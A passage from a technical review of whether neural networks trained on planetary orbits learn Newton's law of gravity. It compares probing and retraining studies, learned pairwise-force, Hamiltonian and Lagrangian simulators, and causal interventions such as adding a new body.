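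The same probe gave a similar result on the board game Othello. A transformer trained on records of games nearly always chose a legal move. Yet it scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently, while a network with no training on the game scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network tended to confuse boards that allow the same legal moves. This makes sense because training to predict the next move rewards only the distinctions that affect the next move. Orbit forecasting similarly does not reward learning a planet's mass, which cancels out of the planet's own motion.

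### Five formulas for one force

Vafa and colleagues also retrained the network to predict the force of gravity. They began with the eight planets of the solar system and supplied the true force at 1 per cent of the recorded points. The network predicted the force poorly at the other points. A simple method that received the true state and copied the force from the two most similar labelled points did well.

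They then retrained the network to predict the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated pairs of a planet and a star, and used the program PySR to search for a formula that summarised its predictions on other pairs. They ran the search once on each of five random samples, which they called galaxies. In the table, *r* is the distance, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, as Internò and colleagues label them.

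| Sample | Formula for the force | Contains distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² | Yes |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*₂) | Yes |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | No |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | No |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | Yes |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(*e*<sup>*m*₂</sup>)) | No |

The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the method that received the true state. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. All five samples came from one retrained network's predictions on one test set, so all five formulas were fitted to the same function. When a search returns five unrelated formulas for one function, the most likely reason is that no short formula fits it. This is still evidence against the network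 having learned Newton's law, which is a short formula.

Three general-purpose language models from 2025 also made mostly poor force predictions in a small test, though the prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces. Vafa said in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

### Whether the orbits contain the planet's mass

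The force-strength test has a serious problem. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but its orbit carries practically no information about that mass. In these simulations the heaviest planets have 10,000 times the mass of the lightest, so the forces on two planets with identical orbits can differ by the same factor, and training on positions cannot teach the network to tell them apart.

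The test design only partly fixes this. Vafa and colleagues added two labelled points from each test orbit to the retraining data. One point gives the product of the two masses, since *m*₁*m*₂ = *Fr*²/*G*, and the force on the rest of the orbit then follows from the distance. But the network has to store these labels in its weights during retraining, for a thousand orbits, because it does not receive them as inputs. The comparison method gets the masses directly as part of the true state.

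Missing masses can't explain the whole failure, however. A network that had learned the star's pull but lacked the planet's mass could have used a typical value for it. The search should then have returned something like *m*₂/*r*², but it never did. In the solar-system test, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit equalled 1, which removes both masses from the problem, and the predictions were still poor.

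A variant in the appendix is stronger evidence. It uses pairs of bodies with comparable masses, which both orbit their common centre of mass. The lighter body stays farther from the centre, so the ratio of the two distances gives the ratio of the masses, and the period and separation give the total mass. So if the record includes both bodies, as in the main data, it contains, in principle, everything needed to calculate the force. A network trained on 10 million such pairs also did badly on the probe, even in an easier version with two labelled points from each test sequence. The formula search returned *m*₁/*e<sup>r</sup>*.

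### Why 7,000 bins make distance hard to learn

Liu and colleagues offer an explanation based on how the network represents position, rather than on mass. Each bin is 1/70 AU wide, or about 2.1 million km, and the network receives it only as a label. Each label starts with a random list of 768 numbers, so neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than bins at opposite ends of the system. The network has to learn from the orbits which bins are close together.

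The trained network that Vafa and colleagues released had learned the coordinates only roughly. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each coordinate from a weighted sum of the 768 numbers that represent it, and the best sum had an *R*² of about 0.86. When they mapped a circular orbit through these numbers, it came out as four blurred clouds of points. They call the poor map a "deal breaker" for any world model, because computing an inverse-square force requires a distance.

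That seems too strong. A network that forecasts positions with an *R*² above 0.9999 must hold fairly exact positions somewhere, perhaps in later layers or in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility. Still, a poor map at the input makes everything after it harder to learn, and their experiments show how to get a better one. In small networks trained on sine waves, the shortfall from a perfect map followed

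$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}},$$

where *V* is the number of bins and *D* the number of training points. Ten times as many bins therefore need about 14 times as much data for an equally good map. Longer lists of numbers hardly helped once they had more than about eight entries.

Raw coordinates avoid the problem, since nearby points have nearby values. But Vafa and colleagues had found that they worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. A network making a long forecast uses its own earlier outputs as input, so small errors accumulate, and the simulated planets often fell into the Sun or flew off to infinity. Bins limit this by rounding every forecast to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training and kept the exact next position as the target, so that the network learned to correct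 a slightly wrong history. With a suitable amount of noise, raw coordinates worked better than bins at every size of training set they tried.

### Two past positions or a hundred

Even then, the network computed forces only when Liu and colleagues also shortened its context, the number of past positions it receives. For each context length, they looked for weighted sums of the activations that give the force, and for others that give the ellipse's shape and orientation. The table lists the approximate *R*² of the best sums.

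| Past positions | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The short-context network is called Newtonian and the long-context one Keplerian. The change from one to the other is gradual as the context gets longer. A network given 100 positions can fit a curve to the orbit so far and continue it. With only two positions, there is little to fit, so it is easier to calculate how the path bends at the current position.

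The Keplerian network gave better long forecasts because fitting a curve to many points averages out their errors. Someone choosing between the two networks by their scores on held-out orbits would therefore pick the one without precise forces.

Liu and colleagues speculate that a predictor needs a Newtonian model to handle situations far outside its training data. They did not test this, but a simple case suggests how such a model could help. Suppose a heavy body flies past, deflects the planet and disappears. Two steps later, both positions in the short context belong to the new orbit, and the forecasts should be good again if that orbit is within the training range. The long context still contains positions from the old orbit for up to 100 steps, and no single ellipse fits the mixture.

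The short context also limits what the network can predict. Every simulated planet in this study orbited the same fixed star, with *GM* equal to 1, so the network could store the strength of gravity as a constant. Two positions are not enough to determine a star's mass, so the "Newtonian" network would keep using the old value if a companion raised the central mass. For the same reason, it could not forecast the original data of Vafa and colleagues, in which the stars had different masses. *From Kepler to Newton* shows that general design choices affect which quantities a network computes, but it does not repeat the original experiment with a better network.

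*JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a later network, trained on simulated positions and velocities, that also produced one of Kepler's laws. Its internal frequencies varied with the size of the orbit to the power −1.4991, close to the −1.5 given by Kepler's third law. A network that fits ellipses and one that calculates forces would both show this agreement, so we can't tell from it which kind this network is.

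### Reading a network without retraining it

Internò and colleagues argue that retraining damages what it is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment, froze the trained network, and fitted one fixed weighted sum of the activations in its tenth layer to the force at the next step. They then tested this readout on 50 sets of orbits with conditions outside the training range, and compared it with other methods. (A table in their appendix lists five galaxies instead of 50 sets.)

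| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Weighted sum of frozen activations | 0.91 | 25% |
| Small extra network on frozen activations | 0.88 | 23% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The readout's low score on raw positions shows that the frozen network had done part of the computation, turning positions into something much closer to a force.

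They attribute the collapse after retraining to narrow retraining data. The original training covered many star masses, but the retraining data had only one, and most of the forces were close to 1. A network can reduce its error on such data with shortcuts that ignore the general relationship between force and distance. The weights in the deeper layers changed by about 10 per cent, compared with less than 2 per cent in the early layers, and the deeper layers' activations bore little resemblance to those before retraining. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and with its distance from the star each fell by about 0.15, while the correlation with mass did not fall. They think retraining erased the quantities that vary along an orbit and kept the constants.

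This is more plausible because Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit equals 1. Neptune's force therefore peaks at the same value as Mercury's. The Earth's orbit is so nearly circular that its scaled force stays between 0.93 and 1. The correct answer is then little more than an arrow of fixed length pointing at the Sun, so a network that learns this would gain little accuracy from using distance.

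There are also reasons for caution. The correlation fell by 0.15, which is far from a complete loss. The comparison also seems to change the data as well as the method, because Internò and colleagues fitted the readout to examples from the broad original range but retrained the whole network on the narrow set. For retraining, they list a learning rate of 0.001, where the learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Vafa and colleagues had found 0.0002 best and tried nothing above 0.0005, so the repeat may have done more damage than the original.

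Narrow data also can't explain the five strange formulas, because they came from a network retrained on 9,000 varied pairs, with star masses drawn from the full range. Internò and colleagues argue that the retrained network had lost information about the distance and so could not express an inverse-square law, but the formula they quote as evidence, for Galaxy 1, contains *r* twice.

Their own readout failed on two planets of the real solar system. For Venus, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 and the error rose above 50 per cent. For Uranus, the correlation was about 0.8, but the predicted strength of the force was wrong by about 70 per cent. They suggest that the scale of the force drifts near the outer edge of the system. However, Uranus orbits at 19 AU, well inside the range of the training orbits, which extended to 42 AU. The fully retrained network did far worse. For Jupiter, its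 correlation was about −0.9, so it predicted repulsion instead of attraction.

The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from the frozen readout only partly matches Newton's law. The best candidate was 0.1/*r*² plus a leftover term made of sines. The inverse-square part omits the masses of the planet and the star, so at a given distance it would be equally strong around a light star and a heavy one. One of the simpler candidates they list, 1/(1/*r* + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance.

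### Whether a readable force is a force the network uses

*Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), a study of networks that plan routes, points out that a probe can recover a quantity the network doesn't use. This problem is worse for forces, because accurate forecasts make the force readable almost automatically. Over short steps, a planet's acceleration is proportional to **r**<sub>*t*+1</sub> − 2**r**<sub>*t*</sub> + **r**<sub>*t*−1</sub>, a weighted sum of three successive positions. If a network's activations hold the last two positions and a good forecast of the next one, a probe can compute the acceleration from them, whether the network made the forecast from forces, a fitted ellipse or a stored table. Internò and colleagues derive a more general result, that the error of a linear readout is bounded by the forecasting error plus a term for how sharply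 the quantity curves. They present this as a justification for linear probes, but it also means that a successful readout adds less to the evidence of good forecasts than one might hope.

The force could also be read from Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network, which fits ellipses, with an *R*² of about 0.9. Internò and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91, which corresponds to an *R*² of at most 0.83. They tested under harder conditions, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but their result is compatible with a Keplerian network.

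Activation patching is the usual way to test whether a network uses a quantity it stores. Researchers run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as expected. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, the Sun's pull bends the path of a planet at distance 1 by about 0.04 units per step. If the network uses its stored force, replacing that force with one twice as strong should move the next predicted position about 0.04 units closer to the Sun. None of the three papers reports such an experiment.

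In *LAWFUL*, Chen, Parker and Arora (2026) ran this kind of test on the Doppler law, using a network that predicts radar signals from a walking person's movements. Under the law, the frequency shift is proportional to the speed towards or away from the radar. They rescaled that speed, compared the network's response with the one the law predicts, and then used patching to find the components responsible. Nine of the network's 18 components accounted for 91 per cent of the agreement. Citing both the original orbit study and *From Kepler to Newton*, they observe that no published method establishes whether such a mechanism works over the whole range where the law holds.

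The retraining test of Vafa and colleagues measures whether the network can apply what it has learned to a new task after a little training, so it does not show whether the network uses forces in its forecasts either. A network could use forces to forecast and still lose them in retraining, or it could contain a force that can be read out but that it never uses. The three sets of results therefore conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. They fit a network that contains a rough version of the force, does not organise orbits by their Newtonian state, and loses some of what it has learned when retrained on a few examples. The summary of *From Kepler to Newton* for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML goes too far in saying that a network cannot learn the law at all without the right built-in biases, because the frozen network had learned part of the law by the paper's own standard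 of linear readouts.

### None of the tests adds a gravitating body

Vafa and colleagues varied the number of planets, but their planets do not pull on one another. Liu and colleagues simulated one planet around a fixed point. In their shifted tests, Internò and colleagues changed conditions such as the mass of the star, the gravitational constant or the starting speeds. None of the three groups introduced a new body that pulls on the planets already there, so their papers contain no direct evidence about how an orbit-trained transformer would handle one.

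The simulations include only the Sun's pull on each planet, so a network that learned them perfectly would predict that a heavy new body would not change the orbit of any other planet.

*When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) shows that, under certain technical conditions, a method that recovers the law to any desired accuracy exists exactly when, for every two different candidate laws, some permitted experiment gives different results. For example, a circular orbit fits both an inverse-square pull and a spring-like pull that grows with distance. Releasing the object from rest at twice the orbital distance distinguishes them. The initial pull is 1/4 under the inverse-square law and 2 under the spring-like law, and after 0.4 units of time the object's distance from the centre differs by 0.14 between the two.

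The original orbit data covered many distances and many elongated orbits, enough to distinguish an inverse-square pull from a spring-like one, so the failure to learn the star's pull came from the network or its training. But the data cannot distinguish a law in which only the Sun pulls from universal gravitation, and better coordinates, a shorter context or a gentler probe would not change that. To distinguish them, the simulation would have to include at least some systems in which planets visibly disturb one another.

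*Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) comes closer to such a test, with a different kind of network. Each training system contained five bodies under a single kind of force, such as gravity, drag or springs. The test systems combined several of these forces and contained three to five bodies, and the network had to predict each body's acceleration. The study reports that the network could reuse what it had learned about each force in combinations not seen in training. It did not test systems with more bodies than those in training.

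## Learned simulators built from objects and the forces between them

A transformer trained on orbits has to learn from its data that the sky contains separate bodies and that some of them pull on others, and it may not learn this at all. An engineer can instead build this structure into a learned simulator, a network trained to advance the state of a physical system step by step. In the design discussed here, one trained function gives the force between two bodies, and the program adds up the forces on each body. When a new body appears, the program applies the same function to the pairs that include it.

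### One function for every pair

In the simplest version, the acceleration of body *i* is

$$\mathbf{a}_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\neq i} f_\theta(m_i,\;m_j,\;\mathbf{r}_j-\mathbf{r}_i),$$

where *f<sub>θ</sub>* is a small neural network and *θ* stands for its weights. This is Newton's sum of pulls with a trained function in place of his formula. Training compares the resulting accelerations with observed ones and adjusts *θ* to reduce the difference.

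Start with a star and one planet 1 AU away. The program uses *f<sub>θ</sub>* twice, for the star's pull on the planet and the planet's pull on the star. Now put a third body, with a thousandth of the star's mass, half an AU beyond the planet. The planet's acceleration becomes

$$\mathbf{a}_2=\frac{1}{m_2}\Bigl[f_\theta(m_2,m_1,\mathbf{r}_1-\mathbf{r}_2)+f_\theta(m_2,m_3,\mathbf{r}_3-\mathbf{r}_2)\Bigr].$$

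In units where the star's pull at 1 AU is 1, if the trained *f<sub>θ</sub>* is close to Newton's law, the new planet contributes 0.001/0.5² = 0.004 in the opposite direction, and the first planet's net acceleration is 0.996. The program now applies *f<sub>θ</sub>* six times instead of twice, always with the same weights. A plain network with a separate input for each planet would need newly trained weights for the extra one.

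This works only under certain assumptions:

- Forces act between pairs of bodies and add up.
- Someone supplies the new body's mass and position, along with any other property that affects the force.
- The masses and distances in the new pairs lie within the range of the training data. Outside it, *f<sub>θ</sub>* is an ordinary network and can go wrong in the ordinary ways, for example by continuing in a straight line.

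If every training system has one star and planets too light to disturb one another, the data do not determine the pull of a new body with a thousandth of the star's mass, because that mass lies between those of the planets and the star. The function could even learn the Sun-only law by returning zero unless the pulling body is a star.

A new kind of force gets no such help. Compare the two changes to the acceleration of body *i*:

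$$\text{extra body: } \mathbf{a}_i+\frac{1}{m_i}f_\theta(m_i,m_{n+1},\mathbf{r}_{n+1}-\mathbf{r}_i),\qquad \text{new force: } \mathbf{a}_i+\mathbf{g}_i .$$

Training fixed *f<sub>θ</sub>* using data that contain no information about **g**. If the new force is drag, **g** depends on the planet's velocity, which *f<sub>θ</sub>* does not receive as an input. Adding velocity to the inputs would not help by itself, because velocity did not affect the acceleration in the old data.

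### Tests with more bodies

*Interaction Networks for Learning about Objects, Relations and Physics* (Battaglia, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early version of this design. An interaction network has two trained parts. The first computes the effect of each body on every other body, and the program adds up the effects on each one. The second predicts a body's next velocity from its state and the total effect on it. The researchers trained the network on simulations of six bodies under mutual gravity, with the masses among the inputs, then tested it on three and twelve bodies. The table gives the mean squared errors in the next velocity.

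| Bodies in the test | Assuming constant velocity | Network trained on that number | Network trained on six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 0.21 | 0.052 |
| 6 | 82 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 166 | 5.2 | 7.8 |

A plain network given all the data as one long list had an error of 79 on six bodies, hardly better than assuming constant velocity. The interaction network's error rose about thirtyfold from six bodies to twelve, but mostly because the problem is harder, since a network trained on twelve bodies had an error of 5.2. The change in number seems to account only for the remaining increase of 50 per cent above 5.2. One likely cause is that, with twelve bodies, the second trained part receives a sum of eleven effects, which can be larger than any sum of five in training. Battaglia and colleagues found that penalising large effects during training improved the results for other numbers of bodies.

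Later simulators handled far more objects. In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) represented water, sand and a sticky "goop" as particles. They trained a network on water scenes with about 2,500 particles and ran it on scenes with 28,000 and 85,000. They describe the motion in the 28,000-particle scene as visually similar to the true simulation. However, the program computes interactions only between particles within a fixed distance of each other. Extra water at the far end of a tank doesn't change a particle's neighbourhood, so most of the 85,000 particles have surroundings like those in training. Gravity has no such cut-off, so a new planet pulls on every other body. The smaller step from six bodies to twelve is therefore the more relevant test for astronomy.

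Rahma, Datar and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid training of Hamiltonian graph networks using random features*, show how much a network's performance on larger systems depends on the neighbourhoods it was trained on. One network, trained on a chain of 8 masses joined by springs, had very low errors on a chain of 4,096. Another, trained on a 3 × 3 grid of such masses, worked on a 100 × 100 grid, but a network trained on a 2 × 2 grid did not. Every mass in a 2 × 2 grid has two neighbours, whereas masses inside a larger grid have four. For particles that attract and repel like simple molecules, where neighbours change as the particles move, errors remained around 10 per cent when the number of particles rose from 36 to 64.

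Other recent tests also find that learned simulators can handle added objects, but imperfectly. *RiCo* (2026), a simulator of colliding rigid objects, was trained on scenes with 3 to 10 objects and ran on scenes with 270 without retraining. In a scene of spheres, its position error grew from 0.029 after 120 steps to 0.713 after 360, with most collisions occurring in the later part of the run. *EqCollide* (2025), trained on collisions between two soft objects, still worked with more than two but showed larger visible discrepancies. The paper on *PIM* (2026), another collision model, lists new object counts as an unsolved problem.

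Learned predictors handle more objects of a known kind much better than a new kind of object. *UniHam* (2026) tested networks that predict the behaviour of electrons in materials. After training on structures of up to 60 atoms, one network's error on structures of up to 444 atoms was 0.89 times its ordinary error. When the researchers removed whole groups of chemical elements from training, that network's error on materials containing them was 1.9 to 4.1 times its ordinary error, and a second network's error was 6 to 8 times its ordinary error. *Parameter-Efficient Conditioning for Material Generalization in Graph-Based Simulators* (2025) found the same contrast in a simulator of granular material. The simulator worked with more particles in a larger space, but failed when the grains had a different friction angle and stuck together more strongly.

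### Gravity from thirty years of solar-system data

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, applied the pairwise design to the real solar system. They took the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at 30-minute intervals from NASA's records, trained the network on the thirty years from 1980 and tested it on the next three. They did not give the network the masses. Each body had one number that divided the total force on it, as mass does in Newton's second law, and training adjusted these numbers together with the force function. They fixed the Sun's number at 1 to set the scale.

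The network also had Newton's third law built in. For each of the 465 pairs, it computed the force on one body and applied the same force with the sign reversed to the other. It received only relative positions, so the forces it computed could not depend on where the solar system is. Randomly rotating the training data made the network less likely to treat one direction differently from another.

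The predicted accelerations were off by about 0.2 per cent on the test years, but the simulated orbits departed from the real ones after several months as small errors built up. The inferred masses were off by 9.1 per cent on average, with the largest errors for bodies that have little influence on the others, such as the small moons Phoebe, Hyperion and Nereid. This is expected, since a body's mass can be inferred only from its pull on its neighbours.

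The researchers then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. They gave the program PySR 500 examples of the network's inputs and the forces it computed from them. PySR builds formulas from the inputs, constants and the four arithmetic operations, alters and combines them, and favours those in which a small increase in length brings a large fall in error. Out of more than a hundred million candidates, the best-scoring one had the form

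$$\mathbf{F}=-\,G\,\frac{M_1M_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf{r},$$

which is Newton's law. (Dividing the vector **r** by *r*³ gives a force that falls off as 1/*r*².) Searching the orbits directly would have taken orders of magnitude longer, according to Lemos and colleagues. The trained network made the search manageable because its design had already separated the force between two bodies from everything else. The transformer of Vafa and colleagues had no such component, and the same program found no common formula in its predictions.

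The researchers then replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again. The average error fell to 1.6 per cent, making the formula more accurate than the network it came from, and the forecasts were about as good as those from Newton's law with the true masses. The formula also has an advantage at distances that no training body visited, where the network's predictions depend only on how it happens to extrapolate. However, the evidence for the formula still comes from distances inside the solar system, and using it beyond them relies on PySR's bias towards short formulas.

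Lemos and colleagues tested their simulator only on the 31 bodies it was trained on. To add a thirty-second with the formula fixed, a forecaster would need to fit only its mass, but would first have to observe its effect on the motion of another body. *Unsupervised Learning of Latent Physical Properties Using Perception-Prediction Networks* (2018) describes a network trained to estimate such hidden properties from the motion of objects. It improves its estimates as more evidence arrives and passes them to an interaction network that makes the forecast.

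### Familiar forces in new mixtures

A combination of forces that appeared only separately in training is an intermediate case between an extra body and an entirely new force. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* trained a network on one force at a time and then tested it on such mixtures. The forces included gravity, springs, drag and a sideways force that turns moving bodies as a magnetic field turns charged particles. The network, called a Vector Network, assembles its weights for each input from a library of small reusable pieces, so it should be able to combine a piece learned from gravity with one learned from drag.

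The appendix reports how median errors changed when the number of bodies fell from five to three. The Vector Network's error barely changed. A transformer's error grew about 500-fold on single forces and threefold on the wider test set that included mixtures. Mamba, another general-purpose sequence network, had an error about a hundred times larger on the wider set. The error of a graph network, the type of model that includes interaction networks, grew about a hundredfold on single forces but hardly changed on the wider set.

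The graph network's result is surprising because Battaglia and colleagues had found smaller systems easier. The bodies' masses may explain the difference. Battaglia's six bodies ranged from 0.02 to 9 kg, and a six-body system in which three weigh almost nothing behaves much like a three-body system. In the newer study every body had the same mass, so the graph network never received a neighbour of negligible mass and may have come to rely on having four. Neither study tested this explanation. A network that accepts any number of bodies will not necessarily forecast well for every number.

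The researchers also built a control that used one small network for each force and added their outputs. Its single-step forecasts were very accurate, but when it ran on its own predictions, its position errors grew faster than the Vector Network's after about 200 steps. The Vector Network had the lowest drift in five of the six rollout comparisons. These are good results for new mixtures of forces, but the researchers only removed bodies and never added any, and every force in the mixtures had appeared on its own in training.

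### Conserved energy and friction

Some learned simulators start from energy instead of force. A Hamiltonian network, such as those of Rahma and colleagues, computes a single number *H*, the total energy, from the positions *q* and momenta *p* of the bodies. The motion then follows from Hamilton's equations,

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial p},\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}.$$

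Whatever function the network has learned, its energy stays constant, because

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{dq}{dt}+\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{dp}{dt}=\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}-\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\frac{\partial H}{\partial q}=0.$$

This is useful for planets, since small errors cannot steadily add or remove energy and send them into the Sun or out of the system. Under friction the same property becomes a fault. For a body moving in one dimension with potential energy *V* and drag, the true equation is *dp*/*dt* = −∂*V*/∂*q* − *kp*. Hamilton's equations require

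$$\frac{\partial}{\partial q}\Bigl(\frac{dq}{dt}\Bigr)+\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\Bigl(\frac{dp}{dt}\Bigr)=0,$$

because the two terms are the same second derivative of *H* with opposite signs. With drag, the sum is −*k*. No choice of *H* reproduces the motion, so neither more data nor a larger network can help. If a thin gas fills the solar system, a real planet spirals inward while the network's planet keeps its old energy and stays out. The Vector Network study included drag partly to rule out methods of this kind.

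The fix is to add friction as a separate term. Rahma and colleagues trained their networks without outside forces, then added uniform gravity by hand when running them. A modeller who knew the drag law could add drag in the same way. Port-Hamiltonian networks include a term for energy losses from the start and can learn its size, but only from data in which friction acts.

A Lagrangian network computes a single quantity, the Lagrangian, which in simple cases is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The motion follows from the principle of stationary action, which says that small changes to the real path between two fixed points leave the total of the Lagrangian over time unchanged to first order. *Machine learning and serving of discrete field theories* (2019) used this principle to learn from simulated orbits of Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Ceres and Jupiter. Without being given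 Newton's laws, the model correctly predicted the orbits of a device launched from the Earth's or Mercury's closest point to the Sun at a higher speed than the planet's. The device is a new body, but it is light and only the Sun pulls on it, so this tests the model on new orbits under a known force.

If the learned Lagrangian does not change with time, the network again conserves its own energy, which may differ from the true energy. In *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, Kalabalık, Çağlar and colleagues (2026) measured both for three simulated particles. The network's own energy stayed constant to about one part in a million, but the true energy of the predicted motion differed from the correct value by a median of 11.5 per cent over the run and 26.6 per cent by the end. Checking only that the network conserved its own energy would not have revealed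 this error.

### A small effect beside a large one

Kalabalık and colleagues chose a force that breaks the pairwise assumption, because no sum of forces between pairs can reproduce it. Three neutral atoms exert an extra force on one another that depends on the shape of their triangle. It pushes them apart when the triangle is compact and pulls them together when they are nearly in line. The team therefore gave their network all three distances and all three angles at once, and trained it to learn a potential energy for the whole triangle.

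When this was the only force, the network learned it to within about 1 per cent over most of the region that the training data covered densely. A second network, trained on data that covered the same range of distances but in which close triangles were rarer, had errors of at least about 100 per cent throughout the same comparison. The main design also learned ordinary gravity among three bodies, with an average error of 2.6 per cent in the accelerations.

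Real atoms also exert forces in pairs, which are much stronger than the three-body force. At a strength typical of argon, the three-body force contributed a median acceleration of 0.009 in the study's units, while a network's error in fitting the pair force alone was 0.045, so the network missed the three-body force. When the researchers supplied the exact pair force and trained the network only on the rest, its error fell to 0.00011 and it recovered the three-body force. When it had to learn the pair force too, it succeeded only if the three-body force was ten times its realistic strength. A similar difficulty arises with planets, because a new body's pull may be much weaker than the simulator's error in the Sun's pull.

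Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Perturbation Theory (NNPT)*, remove the large known part in the same way. They calculated the Earth's Kepler orbit exactly and trained a network only on the correction that Jupiter's pull requires:

$$\mathbf{y}(t)=\mathbf{r}_{\text{with Jupiter}}(t)-\mathbf{r}_{\text{Kepler}}(t).$$

When the same small network had to learn only a correction, its error was 28 to 54 times lower than when it had to learn the whole path. Part of this gain requires no learning, because predicting no correction is already close when Jupiter's mass is small.

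Chen and colleagues then varied Jupiter's mass from 0.05 to 30 times its real value and looked for the smallest network that met a fixed error target. Up to about 15.6 times the real mass, a network with 1,186 adjustable numbers was enough. Beyond that, the network needed 8,578. They attribute the jump to the onset of chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting positions grow rapidly, and an independent rule of thumb predicts chaos at roughly these masses.

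The size of the jump is somewhat uncertain, because the smaller network was the smallest they tried and an even smaller one might have sufficed for a light Jupiter. The error target was also loose, corresponding to a typical miss of about 0.1 AU, or 15 million km. Jupiter's real pull should displace the Earth by far less than that in the 20 years simulated. If the Kepler orbit matches the Earth's starting position and velocity, as the paper describes, a network that always output zero should meet the target at the real mass.

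The study provides little evidence about how a network would handle an unexpected body, because the network's only input is time and the researchers trained new networks on new data for each mass. If Jupiter suddenly became heavier, a trained network would still give the correction for Jupiter's original mass.

### How much of the physics the designer supplied

A sceptic can object that these simulators recover gravity because their designers built most of it in. Lemos and colleagues assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies, add together and have equal and opposite reactions, and that acceleration is force divided by mass. They also gave the network the logarithm of each distance and had it output the logarithm of each force, which turns an inverse-square law into a straight line. The method still had to find how the force depends on distance and on the two masses, as well as the values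 of 30 masses, which is a lot but less than "rediscovering" gravity suggests.

Stein pointed out that Newton's use of the third law assumed that the bodies themselves exert the forces on each other. The simulator has the same assumption built in, so it can't provide independent evidence that attraction is mutual, although its accurate forecasts do show that the assumption fits.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge that their result depended on these choices, but argue that nobody can discover a theory without some constraints. The no-free-lunch theorems support that argument but can't justify this particular set of constraints, because they apply equally to bad ones. A better defence is that the pairwise sum is a fairly weak assumption. Battaglia and colleagues used the same architecture for gravity, collisions and springs, which have very different force laws, and had to train it separately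 on each. Experiments can also show when the assumption fails, as it does for three neutral atoms.

The objection is therefore strong against the claim that such a network discovers gravity from orbits alone, but much weaker against using one to make forecasts. A correct assumption helps predict where the planets will go after a new one arrives, regardless of who supplied it. The danger is that a simulator built on a wrong assumption, such as leaving out a three-body force or drag, may fit the old records just as well if the missing effect was too weak to show in them.

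## Adding a body as an intervention on a causal model

To add a planet to a simulator built from pairwise forces, the program extends its list of bodies and leaves the force function unchanged. Adding the planet is an intervention, a change made from outside to one part of a system that leaves its other mechanisms as they were. A causal model describes a system as a set of separate mechanisms, so it can predict the results of interventions that nobody has recorded. Some computer scientists argue that any predictor must contain a causal model to stay accurate when conditions change. A 2024 theorem supports this claim, under assumptions that adding a body partly violates.

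### Observation, intervention and counterfactuals

Observing a planet's speed and imposing one lead to different predictions. Speed on a circular orbit is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance from the Sun, so a planet observed moving at 9.6 km/s must be about 9.5 AU out, as Saturn is. But if something slowed the Earth from 29.8 to 9.6 km/s, the Earth would fall to about 0.055 AU from the Sun and then swing back out to 1 AU, rather than move out to Saturn's distance.

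In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Judea Pearl (2018) writes *P(y|x)* for the probability of *y* when someone observes *x*, and *P(y|do(x))* for its probability when someone sets *x*. Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels and argues that information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

| Level | Notation | Orbital question |
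|---|---|---|
| Association | $P(y\mid x)$ | A planet moves at 9.6 km/s. How far from the Sun is it? |
| Intervention | $P(y\mid do(x))$ | If something slowed the Earth to 9.6 km/s, how close to the Sun would it come? |
| Counterfactual | $P(y_x\mid x',y')$ | A total eclipse crossed Europe in August 1999. Would it have done so if a companion had joined the Sun in 1989? |

A counterfactual question is about a particular past case, so the answer has to use what actually happened. For the 1999 eclipse, a forecaster can take the recorded positions from 1989, add a companion with 0.0001 of the Sun's mass and rerun the calculation. In the new calculation, the eclipse comes about an hour and a half late and its track falls more than 20° further west. This works because chance has almost no effect on the orbits. Chance has a large effect in medicine, and nobody can give a patient a drug and also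 see how the same patient would have done without it.

### Mechanisms that stay fixed

The usual causal model is a network in which each variable depends on its direct causes, pa<sub>*i*</sub>:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i).$$

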